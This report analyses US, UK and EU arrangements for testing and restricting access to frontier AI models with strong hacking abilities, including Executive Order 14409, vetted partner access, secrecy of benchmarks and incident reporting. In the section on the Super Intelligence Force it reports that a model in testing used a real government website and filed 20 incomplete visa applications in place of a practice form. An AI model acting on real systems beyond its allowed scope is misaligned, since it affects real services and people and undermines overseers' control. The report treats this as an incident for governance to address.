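OpenAI's approach takes less away from the public, since chemists and novelists can still use a model that is good at breaking into networks. But it relies on the safeguards, because any user with the right jailbreak could get the model to do the dangerous task. Project Glasswing didn't have this weakness because outsiders could not use the model, but it depended on choosing trustworthy partners and on those partners keeping their access secure. By June Anthropic had combined the two approaches, with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for approved defenders.

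Vetting can go wrong too. Before the export control, US officials worried about a South Korean telecommunications company to which Anthropic had given Mythos. They considered export controls then, but held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access, according to a report that Rep. Liccardo's office reproduces. Because the list of users was short, officials could object to one by name, and Anthropic could remove it without disturbing the others.

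The value of a head start for defenders depends on what they do with it. In an invented example, suppose they fix 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month, and attackers get a comparable model after five months. By then the defenders have fixed about 41% of the flaws (1 − 0.9⁵). But if users take three months to install a fix, only the fixes from the first two months, covering 19% of the flaws, protect anyone by then. Getting people to install updates faster could therefore do as much good as holding the model back for longer.

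### Who gets access first

The obvious complaint about vetted access is that it favours organisations that are already large, well connected and American. The first to get Mythos 5 back were US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, while foreign partners had to wait. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners in June. In The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts the case for extensive safety testing but objects to "the government picking the customers". (Executive Order 14409 gives officials a part in choosing such partners.)

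OpenAI defended its own release as a "short-term step" and the best route to wider access within weeks. Anthropic likewise said it was working with the government to bring back more Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. Starting with big organisations also makes practical sense, because if the maker of a widely used operating system repairs a flaw, a small hospital in Portugal is safer once it installs the update, even if it never uses the model.

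This reply is convincing for widely used software, but not for mistakes in how the hospital has set up its own network, which no software company will find or fix. Small organisations also have the fewest staff to look for such mistakes, so they may need the model's help more than a bank does.

Adding them all to the list would make a leak more likely. If each partner had an independent 1% chance a year of leaking its access, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 40% with 50 partners and above 99% with 500. A sensible compromise would be to approve a few security companies or public agencies in each allied country and let them use the model to check small organisations' networks. The hospital would get most of the benefit without its own account, and there would be far fewer accounts to protect.

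## Dividing authority between the institutions

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 lets developers and government officials together choose which companies get a restricted model first. It also makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models are powerful enough to need restricting, using a secret test that the NSA helps to write.

A single body with several roles can act in a day, needs only one team of scarce specialists, and is clearly responsible for any mistake. However, officials who write a test, mark it and act on the result have little reason to look for faults in the test, and their agency's other duties may influence their conclusions.

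The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe, and critics complained that promotion usually won. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its safety work to a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Soon afterwards, Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Department of Transportation so that the board could freely criticise the department's rules. The board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot order them.

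The institutions have five roles to divide: running the tests, setting the standard for a test result, judging the threat, ordering restrictions, and checking everyone else's work. The people who run the tests can help set the standard, because they know what a score means. They should not judge the threat alone, because most of the evidence for that judgement comes from outside the model. Officials who order restrictions should not write the threat judgement, because they may shape it to fit a decision they have already made.

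Checkers should do none of the other jobs, and they should not tend to miss the same errors as the people who do them. If two teams each miss 20% of serious errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same errors, together they still miss 20%.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3, on new models, gave officials 60 days to set up a scheme. In the text that the White House issued, the scheme has five elements:

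1. A classified benchmark. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, develop a secret process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold for calling one a covered frontier model. They have to consult NIST, the standards agency that houses the civilian testing centre, but the order never mentions the centre itself.
2. Designation. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. NIST is not on this list.
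3. Early access. A developer may give the government a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. Trusted partners. The developer and the government together select the organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
5. No licensing. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

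Crossing the threshold has few formal consequences. The developer can offer access and help to pick partners, but it does not have to fix anything or wait. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order does not require any delay between that day and the public release.

A developer can decline to hand over a model but cannot stop the NSA from designating it. Christopher Koopman, who runs the non-profit Abundance Institute, objects that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark the agency uses (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order lets officials share their assessments "as appropriate", and its last section states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

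The clause against licensing covers only what Section 3 authorises. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the export control on Claude Fable 5 ten days later did not contradict the order's wording, although it was hard to reconcile with its spirit. A commentator in Just Security argues that the president could not have created a licensing requirement by order anyway, and that courts would quickly block one without a basis in statute.

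The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a virus but was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. That is a reasonable limit for a test run by the NSA, which is expert in hacking but has no particular expertise in virology. Another article in Just Security calls the cyber benchmark a sturdy foundation for reviewing models, and its main criticism is that the scheme isn't binding. But the order leaves biological and chemical tests to a civilian centre that was losing influence at the time.

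### The civilian testing centre

CAISI's first agreements, made when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, gave it access to major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out other leading developers. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified settings.

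Experts from other agencies can join these evaluations and comment on them through the centre's TRAINS taskforce. Of existing US government bodies, TRAINS comes closest to what is needed for the judgement, because it brings people from several agencies together to evaluate the same model. However, its members only give feedback and don't make decisions.

The centre's position soon weakened. White House officials told it to take down the May announcement and, in June, to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI pressed the administration to preserve the centre. David Sacks, the president's adviser, worried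 more that overzealous testing would slow companies down, whoever ran it.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) points out that the centre's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A classified report would not have reached most of those businesses.

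By November the centre had still not resumed publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One director had lasted days and the next a few months. Two former officials told the agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and much-needed money. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A commentary in the Slovene newspaper Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, gives $15 million against nearly $90 million, about a sixth.

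But a testing centre is a useful check only if it can report findings the White House doesn't want to hear, and closer supervision makes that harder. The centre still publishes some guidance. In October it helped the NSA and CISA write advice on control incidents, but such advice does not assess whether a particular model is dangerous.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said its voluntary framework for testing AI models was final. It did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start using it, Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Neither the administration nor the developers have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam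 Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted Astra.

The White House also told developers that the scheme would not include open-weight models. On the same day, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, as Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports. But a check before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. The best argument for leaving them out is that they trail the leading closed models by several months, so the government should already have seen similar abilities. That argument fails if a developer publishes the weights of a leading model.

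"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He did not say whether any developer had yet supplied an unreleased model. Defense One also cites a New York Times report that the NSA was already using a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

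The agency therefore has its own uses for the models it assesses, as it does for flaws in encryption. It may want a powerful model kept from everyone else, but it may also be reluctant to start a dispute that could interrupt its own access. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the export control. These motives don't show that the agency has misjudged a model, but they are reasons for someone else to check its assessments.

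The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the export control on Anthropic's models, OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from general release at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given it "the green light". A developer that had seen what happened to Anthropic would hesitate to refuse such a request.

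That argument is persuasive about the pressure, but the comparison with licensing is less exact. A licensing law would set criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, and OpenAI had none of these. An informal system can be milder or harsher than a licence, depending on how strict officials are.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump confirmed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as head of a new White House taskforce called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Intelligence agencies had already been seeking a larger role in evaluating models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On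 AI*.

The force's subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice-president, the defence secretary and the head of the Federal Trade Commission among its members, but no health official. The force has 120 days to report to the president. If the 120 days began on 4 October, the report is due by 1 February 2027. They may have started later, which would move the deadline to around 12 February. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the force as starting work in mid-October, and *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter then.

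Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He may be right, but a body whose head has orders to keep America ahead is poorly placed to decide when an American company should slow down. Congress found the same problem with the Atomic Energy Commission. Unlike the commission, the force is not a regulator, and so far it can only advise and press.

The force has pressed developers to report incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but had found the real one. The force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to design a reporting process, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident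 Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. No federal law requires these reports, as the commentary in Delo notes. The October guidance asks developers to report voluntarily to the testing centre and to a security centre at the NSA, the National Law Review explains.

Investigating incidents is a separate job from collecting reports of them. If the NSA tested a model, missed the behaviour that later caused an incident, and then investigated that incident, it would be investigating its own failure. A small board like the one for transport accidents, with access to developers' logs, would avoid this conflict of interest because it would have no part in testing.

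Companies are also hiring their own auditors. On 3 December the force met the six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January. The auditor is due first, so managers will probably choose it. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress made a board committee responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor and created a public body to inspect the auditors. The published milestones include neither rule, though Clayton, who has cited the SEC as a model for AI, will know both well.

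Congress may change some of this. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to widen incident reporting and add audit duties for AI systems that help build new ones (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Britain and the European Union

Britain keeps AI testing separate from its intelligence agencies, though the two sides work closely together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of an intelligence agency. In the "Zero Energy" test, for example, AISI ran the models and published the results, and an NCSC official judged what they meant for British companies.

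This division is better than the American one because each body did the part it knew most about and outsiders could read the result. However, developers give AISI access voluntarily, and AISI cannot fine a company or stop a release. Both bodies also answer to ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal power that the American and British centres lack. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents about the most capable general-purpose models and to test a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents.

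The Commission approves the code of practice, evaluates models and orders restrictions. But it does all this under a published law, a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model, and developers can challenge its decisions before the EU's courts. It is weakest at judging the threat. Member states remain responsible for national security, so the AI Office has no intelligence agency of its own and has to rely on theirs to learn who might attack.

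### The dispute over secrecy

Some secrecy is necessary to keep dangerous methods from attackers, protect informants and stop developers from training models on the test questions. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* notes that a government would also want to keep early knowledge of offensive and defensive cyber abilities to itself. According to the column, though, there is probably little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

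Secrecy can also hide mistakes, as the 2002 estimate on Iraq showed. Readers could allow for the set-up error in "Zero Energy" because AISI disclosed it. A similar error in a classified benchmark might last for years, and the developer would not know enough to complain. Outside reviewers found the mathematical mistakes in the first US bioterrorism assessment because the government showed them its work.

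Secrecy also reduces trust. An article in Tech Policy Press compares the order with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can later examine. Nobody outside the government can tell whether officials treat rival developers alike. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives one political party early access to a model and refuses the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public cannot rule it out.

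Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models, and the United States would lose a second opinion from an allied institute with six to eight times the budget of its own testing centre.

Officials can publish the standard while keeping the test secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have done this for decades. They gave companies exact limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The precedent is good but imperfect, because hacking ability has no unit that anyone can check, as the length of a key does.

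A description in words would still help. The government could say, for example, that a covered frontier model is one that breaks into an up-to-date company network without human help in at least half of its attempts (an invented threshold). Attackers would learn very little from this, since developers already advertise what their models can do. Officials could also publish how many models they had assessed, how long each review took and how many models crossed the threshold.

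The Congressional Research Service also warns that a government collection of sensitive model details would attract hostile spies. This is a reason to keep few copies and guard them well, but not to hide the criteria.

### Independent assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order's text is less clear, because three departments develop the benchmark together and "such a determination" could mean the choice of threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both. But if the director makes the final decision on both, as the Federation assumes, nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake.

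The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluations independently. Government agencies would still make the final decision. It also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

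The research centres are a sensible choice because they have secure buildings, suitable staff and existing contracts, and don't need money from AI developers. But they depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. One centre on the Federation's list, run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, has the NSA as its sponsor. Such an assessor would catch arithmetic errors but might hesitate to tell its main customer that the whole benchmark was wrong. It would be safer to choose a centre with a different sponsor, such as a Department of Energy laboratory, and to let it report to Congress as well.

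The Federation admits that an extra assessor takes time and resources, but calls this manageable. If the assessor needs ten days after the government's 30, and comparable open-weight models arrive four to six months after the closed one, those ten days use up about 6 to 8% of defenders' head start. That is a real loss, but a small one if the extra assessment prevents a serious misjudgement.

Most of the delay is avoidable. The assessor could examine the benchmark before the NSA first uses it and again whenever it changes. For each new model, the assessor could work alongside the NSA during the same 30 days or recheck a sample of the results afterwards. Only a disputed result would need extra time before release.

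Publishing the criteria for partners would cost almost nothing. If the criteria said, for example, that any company supplying software to more than 100 hospitals can apply, a small supplier could tell whether it qualifies, and favouritism would be easier to spot. Officials would still have to choose among the organisations that qualify, so they should give their reasons to those they turn down.

Neither proposal covers biology or chemistry, because both build on an order about cyber capability. Both also leave open who judges the threat.

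### Who should do what

In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence already combines the views of many agencies and records their dissent in the National Intelligence Estimates. Its analysts could write the threat judgement on a model, with scientists checking the technical steps and the health department assessing the health consequences, much as the homeland security and health departments share the work under BioShield. The analysts should work separately from the Super Intelligence Force, even though Clayton leads both, because the force also has to keep America first.

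The power to restrict a model belongs with a minister or regulator who has a clear mandate from the legislature. A jailbreak can spread within hours, so the official should be able to order a pause of a few days before the full threat judgement is ready. A longer restriction should require that judgement in writing and allow an appeal. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. Courts are the more practical check on a short order, because a judge can hear an urgent case much faster than Congress can pass a law.

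The table below is this report's own synthesis. No government has adopted it, and a small country may have to rely on its allies for some of these institutions.

| Institution | What it supplies | What it should not decide alone | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The model, first tests, logs, records of misuse, safeguards | Whether its own model is safe enough to release | The civilian testing centre, and auditors its managers did not choose |
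| Civilian testing centre (CAISSI, AISI) | Repeatable tests with published methods | How likely an attack is, or whether to restrict a model | Outside researchers and foreign testing centres |
| Scientists in the field | The limiting step, and whether a method would work | How many people would try it | Scientists with no tie to the developer, and laboratory trials |
| Intelligence agencies (NSA, GCHQ) | Attackers' intentions and means, and classified cyber tests | The threshold, the models above it, and who gets early access | Assessors with clearances and another sponsor, and legislators' intelligence committees |
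| Cyber defence agencies (CISA, NCSC) | The state of real networks, and how attacks succeed | Whether defenders' needs justify a release | Network operators and incident records |
| Police | Criminal cases and failed attempts | Which private conversations companies must report | Courts and privacy regulators |
| Health agencies | The likely number of victims, and how far defences would reduce it | How likely a deliberate attack is | Independent epidemiologists |
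| Risk analysts with clearances | The combined threat judgement, with ranges and dissents | How much risk is acceptable | Outside reviewers, and later evidence |
| Legislature | The limit on risk, and the legal powers to enforce it | Whether a particular model exceeds the limit | Voters and courts |
| Minister or regulator | The order to restrict a model or lift a restriction | The facts on which the order rests | Courts and the legislature |
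| Incident investigators | The causes of failures, and recommendations | Penalties or restrictions | The legislature, and experts who can see the logs |
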